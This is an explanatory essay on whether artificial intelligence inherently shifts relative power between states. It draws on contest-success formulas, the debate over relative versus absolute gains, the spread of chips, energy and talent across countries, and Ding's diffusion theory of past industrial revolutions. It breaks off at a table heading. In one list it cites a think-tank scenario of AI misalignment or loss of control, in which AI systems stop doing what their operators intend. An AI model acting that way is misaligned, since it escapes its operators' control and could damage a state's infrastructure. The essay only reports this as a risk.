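# Does AI Inherently Create Strategic Advantage, and Can It Be Developed Without Shifting Relative Power?

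## What is a strategic advantage, and when does a new technology change it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that builds systems to do work that otherwise takes human thought, such as writing software, reading satellite images or planning the movement of supplies. Governments value these systems for the income they may bring and for their uses in war and intelligence. A state can gain in both areas and still be no stronger relative to its rivals, because they may have gained as much. Whether AI inherently shifts the balance of power between states, and whether anyone could build, release or govern it without shifting that balance, therefore depend partly on what one compares.

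### Relative power and strategic advantage

Relative power is one state's capabilities compared with another's. Capabilities are whatever a state can bring to a dispute, including troops, weapons, industrial output and technical skill. *Asymmetry, Parity, and (Civil) War*, which asks whether theories of power between states help explain civil wars, treats relative power as the weaker side's capabilities divided by the stronger side's. A value of one means parity, and a value near zero means extreme asymmetry. One can also measure relative power as a state's share of the two sides' combined capabilities, which carries the same information as the ratio, or as the difference between their capabilities, which does not.

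Any such figure holds only for a particular place. *Neo-institutional realism* (Lieshout, 1992) cites Kenneth Boulding's "law of diminishing strength", by which a state can field less force the further from home it operates. If a state with 60 units of power loses a third of them on the way to a distant strait, it has no power advantage there over a local rival with 40 units.

A strategic advantage is a difference in capability that lets one state obtain from a rival what it otherwise could not. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon, 2018) models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack, and whose arms also influence how they settle disputed issues. A state may therefore use its advantage to get better trade terms or a border slightly further out without going to war.

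A shift in relative power also need not increase danger. *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025) reports that scholars still disagree about whether an even or a lopsided balance of power is more likely to lead to military disputes.

General-purpose technologies are the strongest candidates for shifting relative power across the board. They keep improving, find uses across most of the economy and need complementary changes before they bring large benefits. Electricity is the usual example. A power station does little for a country that has no wiring, no motors and nobody who knows how to lay out a factory around them. Economists call these requirements complements, and they call the spread of a technology into actual use diffusion. Because a technology's benefits depend on both, the state that invents it may not be the one that gains power from it.

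### Three meanings of "inherently"

People who seem to disagree about whether AI inherently creates strategic advantage may have different claims in mind.

The claim that AI inherently creates strategic advantage can be read as saying that AI necessarily shifts relative power, in every possible case. A single conceivable way of developing AI without shifting relative power would refute this reading, even if no one was likely to follow it.

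The default reading is weaker: AI shifts relative power unless somebody acts to prevent it. On this reading, a treaty or a policy of sharing might still cancel the shift. The relevant evidence is what happens when firms and defence ministries go about their ordinary business.

On the tendency reading, AI shifts relative power in some circumstances but not in others. The outcome might depend on how fast rivals can copy an advance, or on who owns the computing power. Counterexamples do not refute this kind of claim, so it is easy to defend but can easily become too vague to be informative. Anyone who makes it therefore needs to specify the circumstances in which AI shifts power.

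### Shares and gaps

Suppose state A has 60 units of power and state B has 40, and a new technology doubles both. A now has 120 and B has 80. A's share of the total is still 60%, but the gap between them has grown from 20 units to 40. If the technology instead adds 20 units to each side, the gap stays at 20 and A's share falls to 57%.

A technology is neutral if it leaves relative power unchanged. An analyst who compares shares will conclude that the doubling was neutral and the equal addition reduced A's lead, while one who compares gaps will conclude that the equal addition was neutral and the doubling favoured A.

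States A and B, which start with 60 and 40 units of power, cannot grow and keep both the ratio and the gap between them. Keeping the ratio requires A = 1.5B, and keeping the gap requires A = B + 20. Both equations hold only when 0.5B = 20, which gives B = 40 and A = 60, their starting levels. The same holds for any unequal pair. If the ratio is r and the gap is d, then B must equal d/(r − 1), which is a single number. Only states that start with equal power can grow and preserve both measures.

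The two measures give opposite results when A's gain falls between the two kinds of neutrality. If B gains 20 units, A needs 30 to keep its share but only 20 to keep its gap. If A gains 25, the gap widens, so B can say that it has fallen further behind, but A's share slips to just under 59%, so A can say that its lead is eroding. Both complaints are accurate, and each government could believe in good faith that the other had come out ahead. If A gains more than 30, both measures favour A, and if A gains less than 20, both favour B.

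When two states are unequal, any change in their capabilities alters the ratio or the gap between them. This makes it trivially true that AI necessarily shifts relative power, but the same is true of a better strain of wheat. A claim about AI in particular must name a measure of relative power and show that AI changes it. Anyone who proposes a neutral way of developing AI must also say which measure would stay fixed.

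### What decides a contest

The choice between shares and gaps matters because they can imply different odds in a fight. Economists describe those odds with a contest success function, a formula that turns the resources each side commits into its chance of winning or its share of the prize. Jack Hirshleifer's *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (1989) compares two families of such formulas. The paper starts with lobbying, where firms spend money to win privileges from a government, and extends the argument to wars, elections, strikes and lawsuits.

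In the ratio form, which Hirshleifer took from the economist Gordon Tullock, A's chance of winning is

A^m / (A^m + B^m).

The exponent m, which Hirshleifer calls the mass effect parameter, sets how much having more units helps. With 60 units against 40, A's chance of winning is 60% if m is 1, 69% if m is 2 and 77% if m is 3. Doubling both sides multiplies every term by 2^m, which cancels, so A's chance doesn't change.

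In the difference form, A's chance is

1 / (1 + exp(−k(A − B))),

where exp is the exponential function and k sets how much each unit of the gap counts. Plotted against A's resources, this gives an S-shaped logistic curve, steepest where the two sides are equal. Take k = 0.05 for illustration. A gap of 20 gives A a 73% chance, and after both sides double, the gap of 40 gives A 88%. B has twice the power it had, and its chance of winning has dropped from 27% to 12%.

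| Case | A | B | A's share | Gap | A's chance, ratio form (m = 2) | A's chance, difference form (k = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 40 | 60% | 20 | 69% | 73% |
| Both double | 120 | 80 | 60% | 40 | 69% | 88% |
| Each gains 20 | 80 | 60 | 57% | 20 | 64% | 73% |
| A gains 25, B gains 20 | 85 | 60 | 59% | 25 | 67% | 78% |

A bargain over territory shows how better odds become a strategic advantage. Suppose A and B dispute land worth 100, A holds 70 of it, and a war would cost each side 5. Before the doubling, A can expect 73 − 5 = 68 from fighting, less than it already has. After the doubling, it can expect 83. A can now demand another 13 under threat of war, and B is better off agreeing, because it would keep 17 and could expect only 7 from fighting. Under the ratio form, the doubling would not have let A demand any more land.

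Hirshleifer expected the ratio form to fit contests close to ideal conditions, with an undifferentiated battlefield, full information and weapons that do not lose their effect. The difference form suits contests with sanctuaries and refuges, poor information, and victors who tire or turn to other matters. The two forms differ most over surrender. A side that commits nothing loses everything under the ratio form if its opponent commits anything at all, but keeps a share under the difference form. With k = 0.05, a state that offers no resistance to 60 units of force still keeps about 5% of the prize, which Hirshleifer thought reasonable because a conqueror has to spend effort finding and extracting the spoils.

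Rivalry between large states seems closer to the second description, because they have deep territory and hidden forces, and each knows only part of what the other can do. That is a reason to take gaps seriously, but the difference form assumes that k stays the same as forces grow. If each unit of the gap counted for half as much once both sides had doubled, k would fall to 0.025, the product of k and the gap would be the same as before the doubling, and A's chance would return to 73%. So the result that shared growth favours the leader depends on k staying constant, which may not hold in a given kind of contest.

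Hirshleifer argued that an army gains most when it goes from slightly smaller than its enemy to slightly larger. As evidence for this shape of curve, he cited T. N. Dupuy's study of combat between Allied and German forces in the Second World War. Dupuy's curves turned close to the point of equal forces, with a slight displacement that he attributed to the greater effectiveness of German units. *An axiomatization of difference-form contest success functions* (Cubel and Sanchez-Pages, 2015) later gave the formula a basis in axioms. The axioms clarify what one assumes in using the difference form, but evidence like Dupuy's is still needed to determine which wars fit it.

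Technology enters these formulas through a coefficient for how effective each side's resources are. Hirshleifer mentioned this coefficient but left it out for simplicity. When it is included, a technology that doubles both sides' effectiveness has the same effect as doubling both sides' resources in the example of 60 and 40. In the difference form, this is equivalent to doubling k.

A technology that changes neither the ratio nor the gap between two sides' capabilities can still upset a peace that depended on force being a poor investment. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, two equal sides face a prize worth 100, with k = 0.04. Neither commits any effort to the contest, and each takes 50. The peace holds because the first unit of effort would raise a side's expected winnings by k × 100/4 = 1, which is exactly what the side gives up to make that effort. If both sides gain a technology that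 doubles the effect of each unit, the first unit brings in 2 while the side still gives up only 1. Each side then has a reason to arm, although the two remain equal.

Peace is no more likely under the ratio form, because mutual disarmament is never stable. When both sides are unarmed, either can raise its chance of winning from half to certainty by committing even the smallest amount of resources to fighting.

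### Why states mind a rival's gains

A government that cared only about its own citizens' income would have little use for any of these measures. Realists and neoliberal institutionalists, two schools of international relations, long disputed whether states care about more than that. Both start from anarchy, which here means that no authority above states enforces their promises. Institutionalists hold that states care mainly about their own gains and that institutions can help them cooperate.

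Joseph Grieco's *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) makes the realist case that a state has to ask who gains more from a deal, as well as whether it gains, because a partner may later become an enemy. Grieco described states as "defensive positionalists", whose first concern is to stop others from improving their relative capabilities. Such a state will turn down a deal that brings it large gains if it expects its partner to gain more.

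Grieco also expressed the idea as a formula, in which a state values a deal at its own gain minus s times the amount by which its partner's gain exceeds its own. Here s is the state's sensitivity to such differences (Grieco's letter was k). Lieshout tested the formula on a deal worth 25 to one state and 60 to its partner. If s is 0.7, the first state values the deal at 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5 and accepts it, although it would refuse under Grieco's verbal rule that states reject deals which favour the partner. With the formula, the state refuses only if s exceeds about 0.71.

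Lieshout's other objection is that a state facing certain destruction by a third party will join an alliance that favours its ally, because it compares joining with what will happen if it stays out.

Grieco's formula depends on the difference between the two states' gains. If the states with 60 and 40 units each gain 20, the difference is zero and neither objects, although A's share falls. If both double, A gains 60 and B gains 40, so B values the change at 40 − 20s and refuses only if s is above 2. A leading state concerned with its share would resist the equal gain of 20.

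Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, doubted that a concern for relative gains is one of a state's basic preferences, and used a simple game-theoretic model to trace it to the constraints that states face. The key constraint is whether one side can turn its gain into force against the other. If one state earns more than its neighbour from a trade deal and can spend the difference on an army that would win a war with few losses, the neighbour has good reason to mind. If geography or a strong deterrent makes attack hopeless, the same difference in earnings is not a threat. How much a state worries about relative gains therefore depends partly on the offence-defence balance (how easy attack is compared with defence at a given level of spending).

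The blog post *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) sides with Powell in this dispute and adds two points that bear on technology. The first is that some goods are fixed in size. When two states divide a border zone, whatever one gets the other loses, and later goodwill does not change the division. The post's example is the 1993 agreement between China and India, which confirmed a line that China had largely imposed and left India with less than it wanted. A technology that makes both countries richer does not create more land between them, so even shared growth leaves some disputes in which every gain is relative.

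The post's other point is that the argument for cooperation in repeated games assumes both players survive. Institutionalists often argue from the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would do better if both cooperated. With the post's payoffs, each player loses 15 over three rounds of mutual defection and 3 over three rounds of cooperation, so cooperation appears better in the long run. But if a lead lets one side eliminate the other, the game ends before those totals are reached. States therefore fear falling behind most when they believe a lead could become permanent. One example is what the research institute RAND calls a decisive economic advantage, a lead that economic feedback widens until the follower cannot restore the balance.

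In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, Duncan Snidal (1991) accepted that a concern for relative gains obstructs cooperation between two states, but showed that it matters much less when there are more than two. Suppose state A has 60 units and state B has 40, and a deal would give A 10 more and B 15 more. If they were the only two states, A's share of the total would fall from 60% to 56%, and a state concerned about its share would refuse. If there is also a third state, C, which has 100 units and gains nothing from the deal, A's share rises from 30% to 31%. A loses ground to B but more than makes up for it against C, a gain it would forgo by refusing the deal.

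Grieco did not accept this. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993), an exchange among the three men, he objected that Snidal had avoided the realist argument through his choice of assumptions, and that Powell's model, though constructive, left out other sources of sensitivity to relative gains. Snidal replied with a further proof that his result about the number of states did not depend on those assumptions. He had already allowed an exception when a few states dominate, because relative gains may then still shape who cooperates with whom. If two states hold most of the world's capacity to build advanced AI, a bargain between them falls under that exception, while smaller states that deal with one another have much less reason to worry about who gains more.

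## Why would AI shift relative power by default?

The usual case for expecting AI to change the balance between states rests on three premises:

1. AI raises a state's economic, military and scientific output.
2. More output of these kinds gives a state more power.
3. States differ in their complements, such as computing power, energy and skilled workers, so they gain unequally from AI.

It follows that AI shifts relative power unless something prevents it, which is the default reading of "inherently".

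The argument depends most on the third premise. If AI raises the power of states A and B by half, from 60 and 40 units to 90 and 60, the first two premises hold, but A's share of the total is still 60%. If B's power instead rises by only 40%, to 56, A's share rises to 62%. If B's power rises by 60%, to 64, A's share falls to 58%. Shares shift only when the two states' percentage gains differ, though the amount that AI adds to power limits how large the shift can be. An analyst who compares the gap between the states' power, rather than their shares, needs a slightly different third premise, that the states gain different amounts of power.

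The three premises do not establish which state will gain relative power. The Georgetown University research centre CSET (2021) compared major innovations to changes in a natural environment. A state gains or loses depending on its existing population, resources, institutions and policies, and a former disadvantage may become useful. For instance, a country with a shrinking workforce might gain more from software that replaces clerks than a country with millions of young people looking for office jobs.

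Experts also disagree about how much AI will add. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts their published views into groups. Supporters of the "dominance doctrine" expect the first state or company with sufficiently advanced AI to gain overwhelming superiority over everyone else. Supporters of the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to take over many human tasks and speed up growth and science, without producing weapons that let one side prevail over all others. Both groups accept the first premise, but supporters of the replacement doctrine can accept the whole argument and still expect only a modest shift. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, likewise argues that AI's effect on geopolitics depends on how the technology develops, particularly on whether models keep improving as developers add data and computing power.

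### Economic gains and the arms budget

An AI system with no military use can still add to a state's military power, because a government can move money from one use to another. Suppose a state has an income of 100 and spends 90 on civilian needs and 10 on arms. AI then makes its hospitals, farms and tax offices more productive, and income rises to 105. If the government keeps civilian spending at 90, it can spend 15 on arms, so a 5% rise in income pays for a 50% rise in the arms budget. A rival that began with the same budget and gained nothing from AI would have to cut civilian spending from 90 to 85 to match that.

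The government may prefer to cut taxes or pay off debt. If it keeps spending a tenth of its income on arms, the arms budget rises only to 10.5. Turning money into military force also takes time, since a shipyard cannot hire more welders until they have been trained, so fungibility matters more over a decade than in a crisis. But a cautious rival has to plan for what the state could do with the extra 5 as well as for what it does. The worry about relative gains that Powell described can therefore arise even over a technology that contains no weapon.

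Private investment can also pay for research tools that governments later use. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, puts private AI investment in the United States at over $100 billion in 2024, and expected US Department of Defense spending on research, development and testing at about $140 billion in 2025. It concludes that governments will gain a way to speed up science from a civilian effort comparable in scale to their own defence research.

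Income from AI is very uneven so far. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of studies by the research institute Epoch AI, includes an estimate that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much AI revenue as the American firms OpenAI and Anthropic combined. But revenue is a poor guide to how much AI raises national output. A Chinese factory that runs a free model adds to China's output without adding to an AI firm's sales.

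### Military functions

Pruet and colleagues list several general functions of statecraft that AI could improve: scientific research, awareness of a changing situation, planning, forecasting and the efficient use of resources. The security experts they interviewed also mentioned logistics, intelligence and cyberattacks. Improving most of these functions makes existing forces more effective. If two armies have the same number of trucks, the one that predicts breakdowns and plans better routes will deliver more ammunition. In the contest formulas, this raises the effectiveness of each unit of resources. The size of the increase in practice depends on whether armed forces adopt the tools.

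Some of these gains could come in jumps. Pruet and colleagues describe a planner by how many successive decisions it can reliably think through. For example, seizing a lightly defended depot might look worthwhile through the first five decisions, but at the sixth the attacker finds it has been drawn away from its own supply line. A staff that improves from planning three decisions ahead to five gains nothing here, because it still falls into the trap. A staff that can plan six ahead avoids the trap and can set similar ones for its enemy. This argument is theoretical, and how many real operations have this structure is an empirical question.

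### Scientific results and the means of producing them

Scientific progress changes which weapons and sensors a state can build. The United States, two other NATO members, and Russia rely partly on hard-to-find submarines for nuclear deterrence. In a thought experiment, Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast as before, so that ten years bring a century of progress. When the last of the twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines first deployed, science would already be fifty years beyond the level expected at the end of the submarine's service life. Pruet and colleagues do not predict when, or whether, such an acceleration will come.

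Whether faster science shifts relative power depends on how much of it rivals can use. Anyone can use a published result, but laboratories and tacit skill, which people acquire by practice and cannot fully write down, stay with those who have them.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it had published 722 mathematics manuscripts by a model it had not released. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. The Next Web, a technology news site, reported OpenAI's warning that results without such proofs could contain errors. A mathematician in Shanghai could read the manuscripts as soon as one in Boston could, and could check the Lean proofs without trusting OpenAI. Releasing the theorems was therefore close to neutral between states with capable mathematicians. But OpenAI kept the model, and with it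 the ability to choose the next problems and produce the next results.

Mathematics is also unusually easy to share, because it needs almost no equipment. Pruet and colleagues report that AI has begun to show promise in the search for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, although nobody had confirmed a breakthrough when they wrote. Such materials could make very sensitive magnetic detectors practical at sea. A rival that read the formula for one would still need furnaces, pure ingredients and technicians who knew from experience why samples fail.

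A discoverer can also keep a finding secret. Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, discovered public-key cryptography, the basis of much secure communication today, and kept it secret for years before others published it. A state whose AI found a way to break a rival's codes would have an obvious reason to keep that secret too.

It is less clear how much AI speeds up science as a whole. Pruet and colleagues found very few measurements of its effect. They cite Microsoft's chief executive, who wants to fit the next 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25. They contrast this with a warning from the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that progress may slow if AI draws better predictions from a wrong theory, because researchers may then keep that theory for longer. The October manuscripts are evidence of faster output in mathematics, but they don't show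 what will happen in fields where experiments limit the speed of progress.

### Other routes from AI to power

AI could also affect a state's power through politics, public opinion or accidents. Jacob Stokes considers these routes in CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), an August report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can reach human levels of performance on a wide variety of tasks, and proposes five mechanisms through which AGI could affect the balance between the United States and China:

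- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- consolidated influence over the global information environment
- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control, in which AI systems stop doing what their operators intend
- downstream political effects

Loss of control and political effects could leave the state that leads in AI with less power than before, for example if its AI systems damage its own infrastructure or its citizens turn on one another over lost jobs. Stokes therefore advises the United States to cushion AI's effects on society. His report assumes that AGI exists or is imminent, and he describes his method as informed speculation. The five mechanisms are ways power could shift, and he does not try to show that it is already shifting.

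The OpenAI paper, published in February 2026, divides the subject into three dimensions: deterrence and the projection of force, the resources that support national power, and states' ability to understand and adapt to their strategic environment. One of its questions about resources is whether a nation with ten times an adversary's AI computing power could make scientific discoveries decisively faster. Pruet and colleagues do not claim to know, but they observe that models have tended to improve at mathematics, coding and writing at the same time, so the group that first reaches one important threshold may be the first to reach many.

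OpenAI benefits if governments come to regard AI and computing power as essential to national strength, because it sells access to AI and buys computing power on a very large scale. The paper also recommends that governments and AI companies work more closely together. But some of its points run against the company's interest, including a warning that a state could invest too heavily in the wrong kind of AI and lose ground to rivals that spent their money better.

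### Who has the complements

The third premise is empirical, and the best evidence for it is how unevenly the inputs to AI are spread across countries. Researchers have estimated this in several ways. Epoch AI used customs records to trace where AI chips have ended up since 2022, and its earlier count covered large clusters of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) cites figures from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a Chinese government institute. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) added up the electrical capacity of data centres built for AI, including announced projects. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counted notable new models.

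| Measure | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI computing power since 2022 | 72% of world total | about 10% | Epoch AI |
| GPU cluster performance, May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | Epoch AI |
| "Intelligent" computing capacity | 31% | 39% | CAICT, in *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* |
| AI data-centre power planned for 2030 | 73% | 5% | *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* |
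| Notable AI models, 2025 | 50 models | 30 models | Stanford HAI |

The estimate from customs records puts US AI computing power at about seven times China's, while CAICT's figures put China ahead. The disagreement is too large to be ordinary error, so the two counts presumably cover different kinds of machine. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who used Epoch's data on clusters, warned that its figures for China are lower bounds, because they include only verified systems and China reveals little about its computing infrastructure.

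Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that the chips smuggled into China through 2025 had the computing power of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. The median estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of China's AI computing power. That implies a Chinese total of about 2 million H100-equivalents, or about 12% of the 17.1 million that Stanford HAI reports for the world. Using the highest smuggling estimate instead would raise China's share to about 17%, still far below the American share.

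The US government does not own most of the computing power on American soil. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Pruet and colleagues therefore suggest tracking how long a state would need to put such capacity to national use once it decided to. A state with fewer chips but closer control over them might do better in a short crisis than its total computing power suggests.

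Taiwan makes 62% of the world's most advanced logic chips, the kind that carry out calculations (Insurance Journal, 2026). TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost every leading AI chip, and its expansion in the United States began operating in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and without foreign memory chips the figure could fall to around 1% by 2028.

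Energy figures need more caution. The United States had 67% of the world's 13.8 gigawatts of AI data centre power capacity in 2024, and would have 73% of 48.5 gigawatts by 2030 if every announced project went ahead. Such totals favour countries whose companies announce their plans. Federal Reserve staff left China out of their own chart of future clusters because they had too little information. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues more broadly that focusing on the current stage of AI development overstates the American position, and that a fair comparison would include energy, raw materials, communication networks and the devices people use AI on.

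China looks much stronger in talent. It has more active AI researchers than the United States, Britain and Europe combined, according to The Economist's *China's lead in the battle for AI talent*. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reported that half of the researchers who presented at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2025 had begun their careers in China, up from 29% in 2019. Researchers don't always stay where they started, and Stanford HAI, which counts developers as well as researchers, still finds more AI talent in the United States than in any other country. But the number of AI researchers and developers moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year alone.

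Countries differ much more in computing power than in their AI models. In 2025, China released three notable models for every five from the United States, with perhaps a seventh of the US computing power. A state with more chips can run many more copies of an equally good model. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) warned against reading too much into the narrow gap in model test scores, because a larger stock of chips also helps a country put AI to work across its economy.

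Wider participation has not evened out computing power among countries in the past. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (2025) used a long-running list of the world's fastest supercomputers and found that the top 5% of countries held 58% of the capacity in 1993 and 65% in 2023, although many more countries had joined the list by then.

### When capability does not become power

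Critics of the default argument can dispute its first two premises. Stokes points out that a state with AGI would still have to apply it to valuable tasks at a competitive cost. If a team of analysts costs 10 and an AI system that does the same work costs 12, including electricity and people to check the results, the system adds nothing to the state's power. CNAS concludes that converting AGI into power could sometimes prove unworkable.

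The AI boom up to early 2026 gives this objection some support. Pruet and colleagues estimated that the United States had more than five million GPUs devoted to AI, enough to produce in a day several times as much text as all the books ever written. Yet they judged that this output had not qualitatively changed the foundations of any nation's power. Either AI was not capable enough, or people had not learned how to use it, much as early factories simply replaced a central steam engine with electric motors. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told them that the military effect of AI depends mainly on how well organisations absorb it.

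Cyber conflict also shows that a frightening capability can have smaller effects than planners expected. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, notes that cyberattacks have done real damage but have never disabled a whole society, even in Ukraine, where Russia had every reason to use all its capabilities. It adds that defences against human hackers would also limit AI, which has no reliable way to reach a computer that is physically cut off from networks. However, the record from Ukraine is of limited use for predicting what AI could do at much greater speed and scale.

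Because AI is hard to convert into power, states gain less from it, but they don't all gain equally. The ability to reorganise an army or a ministry around a new tool is a complement to AI, and some states have more of it than others. RAND researchers found so many cases of great powers failing to master a new economic era that they suggested failure to adapt may be the default pattern. If that pattern holds for AI, the few states that do adapt could gain a large advantage over the rest, even with the same models. The difficulty of conversion would prevent a shift in relative power only if nearly every state failed to adapt.

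### Dependence and gains for the weaker side

A state that relies on AI acquires new weaknesses along with new capabilities. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) presents a causal diagram in which a state's AI power depends on accelerators (the specialised chips that run AI), electricity, water, data and skilled workers. Growth stops when any one of them runs short. If a country has chips for 100 data centres but electricity for only 60, it can run only 60, and buying more chips will not help. An adversary can therefore reduce the country's AI power by attacking whichever input is scarcest or easiest to reach. Iran has already targeted data centres with drones, and states can also use cyberattacks or economic pressure.

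Clancy and Naugle assume from the outset that computing power determines national power in AI, so their diagram is no evidence for that link, but it is useful for identifying what an enemy could cut off. Geography makes some of these weaknesses worse, since about a third of the AI data-centre capacity planned in the United States for 2030 is in Texas. China depends more on foreign chips, and Epoch AI estimates that it is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. AI might therefore strengthen a state's bargaining position in peacetime while making the state easier to cripple in a war. Its rivals' relative power would then depend on how likely they thought a war was and how much they relied on the same inputs.

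AI may also help weaker states directly. Neil Thompson, who studies the economics of computing at MIT, told Pruet and colleagues that if AI made discoveries all over the world, new places would start producing new things, which could change the balance of power if it happened quickly. A state that lacks its rival's laboratories might also use AI, rather than spies, to work out an algorithm or a principle of physics that the rival had kept secret. One question in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) was whether AGI would change the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive capabilities within reach of many more people.

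Who gains depends largely on how expensive the important capabilities turn out to be. If they require far more computing power than anyone has yet used, Pruet and colleagues expect that only the United States and perhaps China could reach them, and other countries might become militarily irrelevant. If they are very cheap, even small groups could develop destabilising weapons. Relative power shifts in both cases, towards states that already have the complements in the first and towards those without them in the second. It would stay the same only if the leader's greater resources and the follower's cheaper access happened to offset each other, and kept doing so as prices fell and models improved.

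## Did earlier general-purpose technologies change which economies led?

If states differ in their complements, they should gain unequally from AI. It is harder to say whether the differences will be large enough to change their ranking, and the best available evidence comes from earlier general-purpose technologies. During the first industrial revolution, Britain became the most productive of the large economies. The United States overtook it during the second, and during the third, Japan tried to overtake the United States and failed. Political scientists largely agree that technology played a part in these outcomes, but they disagree about which states a new technology favours and how soon the benefits arrive.

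### Early monopoly or late diffusion

Robert Gilpin, and later George Modelski and William Thompson, developed leading-sector theory. A leading sector is a new industry that grows much faster than the rest of the economy, such as cotton textiles in the late eighteenth century or chemicals in the late nineteenth. When one state's firms dominate innovation in that industry, they can export goods that nobody else knows how to make. They reinvest their monopoly profits, and the state's whole economy pulls ahead until foreign competitors learn to copy the products.

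The main challenge to leading-sector theory comes from Jeffrey Ding's doctoral thesis, *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers* (2021), which he later turned into the book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). Ding argues that a general-purpose technology brings its largest gains late, to the state that spreads it most widely. Speaking to The Wire China, an online magazine, he divided technological change into three phases: invention (the first breakthrough), innovation (its first practical application) and diffusion. Leading-sector theory concentrates on the first two. Ding said that may be right for a new drug, but a technology like electricity has most of its effect after thousands of ordinary firms have reorganised around it.

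The theories therefore predict different paths for a rising power. Under leading-sector theory, the rising power should gain soon after the breakthrough by nearly monopolizing innovation, and growth should be concentrated in a few industries. Under diffusion theory, the gains should take decades to appear, productivity should rise in many industries at once, and the rising power should lead in adoption whether or not it led in invention.

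A country can gain more from a modest improvement across many industries than from dominating a new one. Suppose it produces 100 units of output, 3 of them from a new industry. If that industry doubles in size, total output rises to 103. If the country instead finds a method that raises output by 10% in industries that together produce 60 units, the total rises to 106. The broader gain is also harder for a rival to match, because the rival has to change how most of its own firms work instead of copying one industry's product.

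Ding argues that some countries manage this better because of their skill infrastructure, meaning the schools, courses and professional bodies that train large numbers of competent engineers. A country with ten brilliant chemists and few chemical engineers may invent a process that its factories cannot use. Skill infrastructure is one of the complements that the default argument about AI depends on.

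### Britain, the United States and Japan

Ding tests the two theories against each other in three historical cases. He wants to explain how one great power gains a lasting lead in productivity over the others, and he selects the great powers by a measure that combines an economy's size with its efficiency. For each case, he identifies the candidate leading sectors and general-purpose technologies, then checks which theory better fits the timing, the phase in which the leader had its advantage, and the breadth of growth. He also considers whether foreign threats or different national forms of capitalism explain the lead better.

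Inventors had built the spinning jenny and the water frame by the end of the 1760s, but Britain's industrial output and productivity did not begin to rise steeply until decades later. Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony?* (2024), a review of Ding's book, stresses this delay as evidence against leading-sector theory, which seems to fit Britain well because British cotton mills dominated a new export industry. Ding attributes the rise, which the review dates to about 1780 to 1840, to mechanisation across many trades, which cheap iron made possible. Britain could spread machinery faster than France or the Netherlands because it had more mechanics who could build, install and repair it. Many of them learned at mechanics' institutes, which held evening lectures for working people.

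The second case, from 1870 to 1914, is harder for leading-sector theory to explain. German firms made over 85% of the world's dyes in 1913, a near-monopoly in a science-based industry. Yet the United States, not Germany, overtook Britain in productivity, even though it was well behind the scientific frontier and German and British firms had the advantage in new chemical products.

Ding gives most of the credit to machine tools, which cut and shape metal precisely enough to make parts interchangeable. If the trigger of a hand-fitted rifle breaks, a gunsmith has to file a new one until it fits. With interchangeable parts, the owner can order a replacement. American manufacturers used the method first for firearms, then for sewing machines and bicycles, and mechanical engineers who had learned it in one industry could find work in another. A new dye, by contrast, was useful mainly to industries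 that coloured their products.

Electricity also spread further in the United States, which in 1912 generated more than twice as much electricity per head as Germany. But electrification took roughly five decades to bring large productivity gains, because factory owners gained little until they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor. Those gains came largely after 1914, so electricity cannot explain much of a change in leadership that was complete by then. The figures for 1912 are better evidence that the United States was quick to adopt new technology in general. (Armed forces adopted electricity on a timetable of their own.)

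Ding uses Japan's failed challenge to the United States, between 1960 and 2000, as a case in which the two theories predict different outcomes. Japanese firms led the world in consumer electronics and important semiconductor components, and from 1960 to 1990 the leading sectors grew faster in Japan than in the United States. Under leading-sector theory, Japan should have become the most productive economy. Instead, its progress towards American levels of productivity and income stalled in the 1990s, as the gap in computer use between the two countries widened. American universities had trained far more software engineers and computer scientists, and American firms of all kinds used computers. Japan's lead in electronics did little for Japanese firms that still kept their records on paper.

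In his book, Ding also ran a statistical test on a wider group of countries to see whether those with better software engineering skills made more use of computers. This addresses a weakness of his three case studies, which are about great powers and may not apply to other countries. However, the test covers only the first half of his argument, because a link between skills and computer use does not show that computer use then raised a country's position relative to others.

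### China and India

All the countries in these cases were already rich or powerful. The largest changes in relative position during the industrial revolutions happened elsewhere. In *International Industrialization Levels from 1750 to 1980* (1982), the economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated countries' shares of world manufacturing output, including goods made by hand at home.

| Share of world manufacturing output | 1750 | 1800 | 1830 | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 |
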